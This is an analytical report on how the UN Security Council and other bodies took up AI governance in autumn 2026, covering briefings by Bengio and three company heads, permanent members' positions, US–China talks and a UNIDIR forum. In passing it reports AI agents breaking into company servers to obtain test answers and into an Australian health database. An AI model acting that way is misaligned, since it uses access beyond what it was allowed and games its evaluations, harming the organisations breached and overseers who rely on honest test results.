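The argument about dual-use expertise is stronger than the one about agents that escape their tests. Resolution 1540 already covers biological and chemical weapons, whereas a break-in at a software company is far removed from armed conflict or physical harm. Barrot used "threat" in its ordinary sense. He did not claim that the Council had made a finding under Article 39, and he did not need one to hold a briefing.

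The incidents also differ from the attacks CIC mainly worried about, which were those by hidden perpetrators. When an agent breaks into a company's servers to get the answers to a test, no government, army or criminal has ordered the attack. The developers in these cases were known, but they had not controlled their own systems. The most prominent Council meeting of the autumn was thus about a risk that was not central to CIC's report, though CIC's remedies could still help, since members need technical advice on both kinds of danger.

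### What the four briefers asked for

Yoshua Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel had no formal link to the Council at the end of August, but France created a practical one by inviting him. The other briefers were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of the summer's intrusions had hit Hugging Face.

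The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio's call for licensing comes from Stanciuc. The last column adds what the Council could do with its existing powers.

| Briefer | Main requests | What the Council could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one; agreements promoting AI that is safe by design; licences for frontier AI | Ask states to report serious incidents; governments would have to run any licensing |
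| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast reporting and classification of incidents; secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities | Endorse such channels and ask technical bodies to write the standards |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to test models and verify commitments; notification of incidents that matter to global security | Apply resolution 1540 explicitly to AI; ask for advice on verification |
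| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of an agent's actions; stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; wider use of open-source AI | Encourage disclosure, or order states to require it if no permanent member objects |

All four wanted better information about incidents, which was their most practical point of agreement. Governments depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged intrusions by their agents, but another company might keep quiet, and a government might not recognise an AI agent in its own network logs. A common definition would at least let officials in different countries compare cases. It would do little to help an inquiry into a military strike such as the one in Minab, because the armed forces hold the records.

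Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would add less to existing law than it seems to. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its member states to develop such weapons by any method, and resolution 1540 deals with non-state groups. But the convention has no inspectorate, so Amodei's proposals on testing and verification would fill a gap if governments could agree on how inspectors would examine a company's models.

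Bengio and the company heads disagreed about how much to trust the developers. Bengio said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the evidence of dangerous behaviour. He also rejected the argument that competition leaves companies no choice, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down.

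Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned (made to act as intended), monitored and kept safe. If Bengio is right that nobody has a convincing solution, Altman's standard would rule out some of the systems that companies are racing to build. The practical dispute is over who judges the evidence, which is largely left to the company unless a licensing system gives that decision to a regulator. Altman did accept that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

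Delangue was more worried about concentration. He said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning the imbalance between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. According to Reuters, Hugging Face had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. This shows how safety restrictions can hinder defenders, though having fewer restrictions could also help attackers. Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in rules that suit large developers.

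### Where the permanent members stood

A report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), summarises what the five permanent members said on 23 September. It does not cover the ten elected members, so it cannot show how much support each position had in the full Council.

France asked for the most. Barrot said that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged governments to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. In his October article he called the meeting the first step in an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible. That was mostly a hope, since another permanent member had just told the Council it opposed global governance.

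The United Kingdom focused more on what governments should require of companies. Foreign Secretary Miliband said governments must make sure AI is safe and companies are transparent, and must get better at guarding against accidents. In his view, countries can enjoy AI's very large benefits only once regulation is in place. His position on safety is close to France's, but in Shang and Tan's summary he does not ask for a new global mechanism.

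The United States saw regulation mainly as a risk to progress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the rapid development of frontier AI could not be a reason to pause. He warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", but did not rule out dialogue itself. President Donald Trump has argued that the country does not need new AI-specific regulations, according to Reuters. American officials had earlier objected to UN involvement on grounds of sovereignty. The country also has a strong practical interest, because any strict international rules would require the leading American developers to change their conduct the most.

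China wanted international rules and fewer restrictions on technology. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for firm action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. He asked for caution on military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. He opposed indiscriminate attacks and deliberate attacks on civilians, and said humans must always keep the final decision. These points come from Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), which covers his speech in more detail.

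Fu spent much of the speech on access, saying that countries should be free to choose their AI products and that exclusive "small circles" slow progress, hurt smaller states and split technical standards. He did not name the United States, but the criticism fits its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Fu also promoted a new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai that China had proposed, and asked for a bigger voice for developing countries.

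China is open to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it may not want the Security Council in charge. Fu called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and asked for a bigger role for developing countries. They have far more weight in the General Assembly than in the fifteen-member Council, so his request points more to the Assembly. His wording would also let China support UN governance in general while opposing a Council measure that affected its own companies or army.

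Russia agreed that people must control what AI does, but its deputy ambassador said each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. Requiring consensus would let Russia block an agreement it disliked. Limiting talks to governments fit poorly with a meeting at which three of the four briefers ran American companies, although Russia could reasonably object to firms helping to write the rules for their own products.

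France and China both wanted rules made through the UN, while the United States and Russia both wanted to keep decisions at the national level. This was not the usual split of the West against China and Russia. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as alone in wanting AI development to accelerate without government rules. That is fair on regulation in general, but the United States was not alone in resisting binding international rules.

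CIC had predicted that permanent members would resist regulation of the military AI they were developing. That prediction seems to have been too narrow, because at the September meeting the United States also objected to governance of commercial systems.

### What the United States and China agreed, and what is in writing

The Center on International Cooperation identified a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents as one of the main developments of the General Assembly's opening weeks. *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes only a proposal for an alert system to cover AI problems that could threaten national security. The difference matters because an alert system needs agreed contacts and some idea of what counts as an incident.

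Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

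In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published summaries. Bessent's version would apply to all military decisions, including those made with targeting software like that used in Iran. But "involved" could mean anything from checking each target to switching on a defensive system that then fires by itself, and without a text, neither government can easily show that the other has broken its word.

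A working channel between Washington and Beijing could still be very useful. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation might stop China from treating it as a deliberate attack. The Council could not respond as fast. But a bilateral channel would not automatically help other countries. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the day of France's briefing, Australia's government revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a database of health statistics. A US–China arrangement gives Australia no right to be told about such incidents.

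The Council could make the understanding on military decisions more public. China said on the record in September that it supports leaving final decisions to humans. Another member could ask the US ambassador at an open meeting to confirm Bessent's account, and a clear answer would be better evidence of American policy than his recollection of private talks.

### A new forum on military AI and a setback on autonomous weapons

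On 20 October the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a forum on military AI, due to open two days later as part of its new Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The forum differs from earlier meetings mainly because it belongs to a permanent centre and brings companies into the work. ABC News calls it the first international forum for the main players to tackle the issue, but governments, experts and campaigners had already met in Geneva that June, and a separate series of government-led summits on responsible military AI began in 2023.

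Robin Geiss, the institute's director, was vague about what the forum would do but was clearer about two related projects. One will produce voluntary guidelines for companies, based on consultations with defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Geiss argued that companies' design decisions determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate within the law. The other project will study armed groups, which he said were already using AI to plan and carry out operations and manage supplies.

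The work with companies addresses a weakness of the June exchange in Geneva, where most of the big technology firms in the field took no active part. It could also help with attribution if the guidelines called for suppliers to build systems that keep a usable record of the software's recommendations. But companies could ignore voluntary guidelines, and a military customer could still classify the record.

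According to Geiss, all five permanent members helped fund the centre, even the United States, which Klare reports had stayed away from the June exchange. The funding does not commit Washington to the centre's conclusions, but it suggests that Washington will pay for expertise and discussion so long as they do not turn into rules. CIC's recurring briefings would meet that condition. In mid-November, UNIDIR (2026) presented the centre's first six months and invited others to take part.

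In the week before the Council's November debate, around 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to UN News in Global Issues. The failure weakens Russia's objection that Council work on AI would duplicate the Geneva talks, at least on a ban, because there is no treaty negotiation to duplicate. But it also shows that the Council would have few binding rules to apply.

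### The expert group and the autumn debates

The Council's new informal expert group on technology first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in its March study. The new group shows that members could create something more regular than occasional briefings, though it does not disprove CIC's view that a dedicated subsidiary body is out of reach.

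The group has met only once, which is too little to judge it by. It could work country by country, as the Council's informal group on women, peace and security often does. Before the Council renews a mandate in Somalia, for example, the group could tell members how armed groups there use AI. If it instead spends its time on general presentations, it will have the same problem as the Council's open debates.

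Two open debates in the autumn dealt with technology more broadly. On 29 October, during Greece's presidency, the Council discussed how cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks threaten shipping and how technology could protect it, according to Global Issues. The Council had held its first thematic meeting on maritime security in August 2021, so the October debate added technology to an existing subject. CIC recommends a similar approach for country files, and it gives members a more specific problem to discuss than AI in general.

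Greece and France held the presidency in consecutive months, and both had supported the joint statement on AI that Slovenia initiated in December 2025, according to the Stimson Center. Their interest helps explain why AI came up so often, and also shows that the Council's attention to it still depended heavily on who was presiding. Greece leaves the Council at the end of December, and France will not preside again until about the end of 2027.

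On 24 November, during Latvia's presidency, the Council held a debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Global Issues reported that Guterres told members they had a "special duty" to stop competition over emerging technologies from destabilising international peace and security. The debate covered AI-assisted targeting, drones and disinformation, as well as tools for early warning, mediation and peacekeeping, according to the UN News text carried by allAfrica.

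The debate was a fair test of CIC's suggestion that using AI for peace would be a less contested place to begin. In Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Fu Cong agrees that AI and unmanned systems could help maintain peace. But he also used the debate to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up barriers to technology, much as he had in September. A member can support better early warning and still raise its trade disputes in the same debate. CIC's suggestion is more likely to hold in a mission's office, or in a closed meeting about one tool, than in an open debate where ambassadors set out national positions.

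### How much of this to credit to the report

The timing alone does not show that CIC influenced these events. Barrot attributed France's meeting to the summer's incidents, and Security Council Report had proposed the expert group more than five months before CIC published. "Aware but Unwired" is better judged by how well it diagnosed the Council's problems.

In October, Joris de Mooij wrote CIC's own follow-up, which covered much more than the Council. It cites a UN count in which 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. De Mooij saw governance developing among coalitions of like-minded states, between the United States and China, and in the UN's universal bodies, where he thought the various efforts might eventually come together. This makes the Council one of several places for governments to discuss AI, a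 more modest role than the report gives it as the main body for peace and security. The autumn's events fit this view well, because the US–China talks and UNIDIR's work with companies both took place outside the Council.

The table sets these developments against the five gaps in CIC's report.

| Gap | What had changed by early December 2026 | What the Council still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Bengio and three company heads briefed members in September; the informal expert group met in November | A regular programme that does not depend on the presidency, and independent technical advice for the group |
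| AI in country files | Little visible change; the autumn's main meetings on technology dealt with general themes | Questions about AI in the reports and mandates for particular conflicts |
| Attribution | Briefers called for common incident reporting; the United States and China discussed an alert system; UNIDIR began work on guidelines for companies | A way to obtain military and company records after a disputed attack |
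| Threats to the peace under Article 39 | France argued that frontier AI risks fall within the Council's remit | Agreement on which AI-related harms could justify a finding |
| AI in the Council's own work | Members discussed tools for early warning, mediation and peacekeeping in November, after the closed dialogue of 2 September | Money, trained staff and independent tests for tools that missions can use |
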